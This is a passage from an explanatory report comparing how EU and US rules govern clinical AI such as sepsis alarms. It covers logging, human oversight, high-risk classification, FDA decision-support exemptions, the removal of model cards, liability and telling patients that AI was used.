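| 26, deployers' duties | The deployer follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months, reports serious incidents, and gives oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. | Deployer |
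| 86, explanation | A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. | Deployer, for some systems only |

Article 12 leaves the contents of a medical log largely to the provider. The Act lists what a log must contain for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The required entries include the time of each use and the people who checked the match. The Act has no such list for medical devices. In the earlier example of the missed bleed, a log with only the time and the model's output might comply, even though it would not have shown the hospital that somebody had raised the threshold.

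Six months is only the minimum time for keeping logs, and the right period depends on what the system is for. Six months may be enough for a sepsis alarm, because its mistakes usually show within days. But a cancer missed by breast screening may cause no symptoms for a year or more, and a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have them when it needed to investigate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusually specific about human judgement, naming automation bias as something overseers must stay aware of. But it mainly regulates design, requiring providers to make it possible for overseers to understand, override and stop the system. The Act doesn't specify a test of whether overseers actually catch the system's mistakes.

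### How medical software becomes high-risk

Most medical AI comes under these duties because it is a medical device. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, which include EU device law, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require an independent assessment before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs one, but devices in the lowest risk class, which most manufacturers certify themselves, do not. A sepsis alarm would almost certainly need the assessment, since a wrong output can contribute to a death.

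The other route is Annex III, a list of high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and policing. Its health entries include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, software that classifies emergency calls, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. The Danish software that checked emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest would probably belong here.

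How a system qualifies as high-risk under the EU AI Act matters to patients because the right to an explanation in Article 86 and the duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them cover only Annex III systems. If an AI device misreads a patient's scan, the Act therefore gives the patient no right to an explanation or to be told that the system was used, unless the device also has a use listed in Annex III. European data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but mainly when no human is meaningfully involved.

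In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) offer hospitals a ten-step guide that treats explanations on request as a general duty for clinical AI. They also say that a fundamental rights impact assessment, which studies how a system might affect people's rights, is mandatory, but the Act requires it only of certain deployers of Annex III systems. A hospital that follows the guide will do more than the law requires, but a patient who relies on it may claim a right they don't have.

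The same alarm can be classified differently depending on how it is used. On a ward, where it prompts a nurse to check a patient already in bed, it is only a high-risk device. If an emergency department uses it to decide whom to see first, it is arguably also a triage system, and patients gain both rights.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Legislators said that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. Device makers gained one year, since the original date for products was August 2027. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, instead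 describes a postponement from August 2026.

Hospitals may also need the time. In an EU-commissioned study cited by Dennstädt and colleagues, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. An organisation that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Systems already on sale have a further exemption. If a vendor sells at least one unit of an alarm model in the EU before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until the design changes significantly. Hospitals that use the model are exempt too, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

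This protects hospitals from having to replace equipment immediately, but it favours old software over new. Epic's second sepsis model was better than its first at every hospital that compared them. Under a rule like this, the redesign would have brought the second model under the Act while the first stayed exempt. Regulators will also have to decide whether retraining a model on one hospital's patients counts as a significant change. If it does, some vendors may avoid retraining.

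The duties themselves may also be reduced. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where it will limit requirements for products covered by other safety laws that protect people equally well. It can limit the requirements for logging, information and oversight by design, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26, and it may not reduce the overall level of protection.

Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) points out that a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025, meant to simplify device law, could still take medical devices out of the high-risk requirements. Those requirements apply directly only to products in section A of Annex I. The European Parliament wanted to move all product laws to section B, but the final text of the Digital Omnibus moved only machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been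 published* (2026), so medical devices stayed in section A. Unless Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the Commission's separate proposal, August 2028 remains the date.

Manufacturers object to proving the same things twice, once under device law and once under the AI Act. According to the Omnibus, the Act deals with risks particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. The Omnibus also lets companies combine the paperwork. Legislators told the Commission to copy the Act's design requirements into machinery law, but not the deployer's duties. If they did the same for medical devices, a hospital might no longer be legally required to assign oversight to trained people with authority, even if the alarm still had a log and a stop button.

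### Whether the Act covers outbreak warnings

Annex III has no entry for outbreak warning. A service like BlueDot's is not a medical device either, because under EU guidance medical device software must benefit individual patients, and BlueDot informs organisations about populations. Such a service therefore has no duty under the Act to keep logs, publish its accuracy or arrange human oversight. A client who wants to see all the warnings from a given year, including those that no outbreak followed, has to negotiate for them.

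A product built on such warnings could be high-risk. Annex III includes systems that authorities use to assess the health risk posed by a person entering the EU. If a government combined BlueDot's list of exposed cities with passenger records to score each traveller's health risk, Annex III would cover the scoring system but not the forecast it used.

Some lighter duties apply whatever the risk. Since August 2026, providers of chatbots have had to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. BEACON's outbreak reports, which an expert approves before publication, would probably need no label. The exemption relies on the expert's review being thorough, but readers can't tell how long it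 took.

### The American test of independent review

In 2016 the United States Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's control. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software qualifies. A program must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
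2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis of its advice, and not rely primarily on that advice.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA calls software that meets the conditions "non-device" and regulates the rest. Under the fourth condition, according to the National Law Review, the software should describe its inputs, methods, validation and limitations in plain language, and show the patient details that matter to the advice. A program that recommends a narrower antibiotic and shows the laboratory result and guideline behind the recommendation could qualify.

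In Europe, transparency is an extra duty on products that an independent body already checks, while in the United States it can exempt a product from the FDA's checks altogether. Makers of non-device software don't need the agency's permission to sell it and don't have to report injuries to the agency. There are no public reports for such software like those that let journalists count malfunctions in surgical navigation systems and insulin pumps.

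The exemption would make good sense if clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation usually examined it, but the Michigan experiment, in which heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, suggests that they don't. The exemption does not cover software that reads images, but there is little reason to expect clinicians to be much more critical of a list of laboratory results. The statutory wording quoted by Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, refers to software "intended for the purpose of enabling" clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation, so a maker can meet it through design and documentation, without testing what users do.

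The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that it did so without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

Non-device software previously had to give a list of options. According to Hooper Lundy, the FDA now says it will not enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The radiologists who tested GPT-4's advice were more easily misled by a list of five diagnoses than by a single one, even though a list leaves the choice to the doctor.

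The other change, which matters more for sepsis, is in how the FDA treats time-critical decisions. The 2022 guidance gave an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis as an example of a device, on the grounds that software for such decisions goes beyond supporting a professional and so fails the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth condition instead, because someone who must act at once may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. That is a better reason, and it fits the nurse with ten seconds for each alarm. The FDA would still regard a sepsis alarm as a device.

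However, the agency has not defined "time-critical". The term clearly includes an alarm that requires action within the hour and clearly excludes a monthly list of patients who may need a kidney specialist. A score that predicts which patients will deteriorate over the next two days could be classified either way, and its manufacturer makes the first judgement.

### The end of the federal model card

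From January 2025, another federal rule partly filled the gap that the exemption leaves. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but the large vendors seek it because hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Under ONC's 2024 rule, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. People often compare this list to a food label or call it a "model card".

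HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the attributes: who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, what data trained and tested it, and whether it uses demographic data. Users had to be able to read these in plain language on the screen or through a link. A full account of the validation of Epic's first sepsis model might have shown buyers how the company had defined the onset of sepsis.

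ONC has now abolished the requirement. Its original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes 14 but still drops the model card. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that developers no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep the information up to date. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, its audit office.

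Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance was costly and discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from the whole rule, of which the model card is only one part.

A large majority of the public comments on the model card opposed removing it. Some commenters pointed out that its main readers were the committees that buy software and check its safety, not bedside clinicians. This is the stronger argument, because a committee can use a description of training data to notice that a model was not trained on patients like the hospital's own, while a nurse treating a patient has no use for it. ONC's reliance on FDA oversight also fails for the tools that Congress placed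 outside the FDA's authority. The only federal safeguard left for those tools is the rule against discrimination, which a model can satisfy while missing two thirds of sepsis cases.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and to ask again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital group can insist on this, but a small rural hospital with only one possible supplier may have to accept whatever information the vendor provides.

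Hospitals can also keep records of how often their staff reverse the software. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% had approval after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians thus approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not:

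(84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) ≈ 58%

This figure shows how much depended on the human review. It is not an error rate, since the software may forward doubtful requests so that a person can decide. The public knows the figure only because the government kept records and a civil liberties group sued to obtain them.

### One sepsis alarm under both sets of rules

Suppose a company sells the same sepsis alarm, which prompts nurses on ordinary wards to check patients, to a hospital in Lyon and one in Ohio. The table applies if the alarm first enters the European market after August 2028, the FDA treats it as a device, and neither country's rules change again.

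| | Europe, from August 2028 | United States, from 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Must build in logging, override and a safe stop, and supply instructions with accuracy figures. Learns of serious incidents from the hospital. | Must satisfy the FDA before sale and report serious injuries. Owes hospitals no model card. |
| Hospital | Is entitled to the instructions and to information on how to read the logs. Must monitor the alarm, keep the logs under its control, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. | Knows what the FDA publishes and what its contract provides. Must make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination. |
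| Clinician | Can disregard any alarm. Those who oversee the system must have training, authority and support. | Can disregard any alarm, but has no right under these rules to training or to time for review. |
| Patient | Has no right under the AI Act to notice or an explanation, unless the alarm also counts as emergency triage. | Has no general federal right to notice or an explanation. Some states require notice. |

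An American vendor that designs its software to fall outside the FDA's definition of a device would face almost no requirements for transparency, traceability or human override. European rules require more, but mostly cover the obligations of vendors and hospitals to each other. In both places, patients are entitled to less information than vendors or hospitals, even though patients bear the consequences of the decisions.

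European patients are in a somewhat better position after an injury. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives vendors a reason to keep good logs.

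### Whether a duty to supervise protects anyone

Article 14 and the American test both assume that a person can supervise the software. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared the requirements of 41 policies with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, because they often follow bad advice and override good advice.

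Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm by legitimising software that nobody has shown to be fit for use, because an agency can defend a doubtful system by pointing to the official who has the final say. He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could adopt the system.

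In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the control room or cockpit had helped to cause them.

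Better records do not automatically protect staff from unfair blame. If a log records which nurse dismissed the alarm for bed 12, but not which manager set the threshold or that there were 30 false alarms earlier that night, the nurse is easier to blame than she would be without a log.

Other researchers reply that oversight fails when organisations don't give overseers what they need, and that the law can specify those needs. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four requirements: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A nurse who can't switch off an alarm lacks the power, one who sees only a score lacks the facts, and one at the end of a double shift may lack the self-control. Article 26 similarly requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and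 support.

Of these, training has the weakest record as a protection, since wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. The Omnibus has also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Authority may matter more and costs less, since a hospital can write down that a ward's senior nurse may mute the alarm.

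Testing is the most persuasive part of the reply, because it can show whether the rest has worked. A hospital can give staff some cases with deliberately wrong advice, in a simulation, and count how many they catch. The errors that remain are then:

Uncaught errors = cases × share with wrong advice × (1 − share of wrong advice that staff catch)

Suppose two hospitals use software that is wrong in 500 of every 10,000 cases. If staff at the first catch 65% of the errors, about the rate at which the dermatology physicians resisted wrong advice, 175 errors remain. If staff at the second catch 20%, 400 remain. Both hospitals have a human in charge and could document their oversight in the same words. But the second should not count its staff as much of a safeguard, and needs better software, a second reader or a narrower use. A test of how well staff catch errors should also count the correct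 advice they reject, because otherwise a hospital could score well by ignoring the software.

Green could accept most of this, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. The remaining dispute is whether a system may be used before that evidence exists. Green prefers control by institutions, but institutions also fail, as Canada's outbreak service did when its Alerts stopped. He is still right about where the burden of proof should lie. A vendor that relies on human override to make its product safe should have to show how often people override it correctly, and neither the AI Act nor the FDA's four conditions expressly require that figure.

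### Dividing responsibility

In late October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, released a framework setting out how it thinks different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework builds on the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern such systems.

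The American Medical Association's policy since 2019 has been that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under this policy, developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. An organisation should be liable if it requires doctors to use a system in a way that stops them from reducing its risks.

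Under this principle, the vendor of the sepsis alarm would be liable for a fall in accuracy that it knew about and concealed, the hospital for a badly chosen threshold or too few staff to respond, and the nurse for dismissing an alarm about a patient who was visibly getting worse. Doctors have an obvious interest in moving liability towards companies and hospitals, but the rule is sound because holding a nurse liable for a bad threshold will not improve it when she can't change it.

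The principle is harder to apply when several parties could each have prevented the harm, as perhaps the vendor, the hospital and the doctor could have in the example of the missed bleed. A court would have to divide the blame, and contracts may already have shifted it. A company can try to do this before any patient is hurt, as Doctronic did in Utah with terms that capped damages at a small sum.

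### Telling patients that AI was used

Patients can't ask or complain about a system if they don't know it was used. American hospitals have not settled whether to tell them. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covers a debate between the chief health information officer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the chief executive of the company K Health, and a cardiologist from ARPA-H, a federal health research agency.

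The case for telling patients is partly about respect and partly practical, since someone who knows that software read their scan can ask whether a radiologist also looked at it. The case against is that software is now part of so much care that patients would learn to ignore constant notices, as nurses learn to ignore constant alarms. Hospitals don't tell patients which program checks their prescriptions for interactions, and few patients would want them to. A notice may also worry people about a tool that makes their care safer, as AI seems to do in breast screening.

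Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, suggest deciding whether to tell patients about a tool based on how much harm it could do and whether they could act on the information. This is more useful than one rule for all AI. It is important to tell patients beforehand if they will be renewing a prescription through a chatbot, because they can choose to see a doctor instead. But a patient with suspected sepsis can't usefully decline an alarm that has already gone off, and nobody should delay antibiotics to explain it.

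Some states have their own rules. Texas requires healthcare providers to disclose the use of AI no later than the day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. California requires clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Like the European exemption for reviewed text, this exemption gives hospitals a reason to have someone check the messages, though it doesn't ensure that the person reads them carefully.

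A provider could meet a general duty of disclosure with one sentence in the admission papers, but few people read it, and it would not tell patients what happened in their own case. An entry in the medical record about the alarm and the nurse's reason for dismissing it would be more useful to the patient in bed 12. The patient, once well enough, or a relative could read it afterwards.
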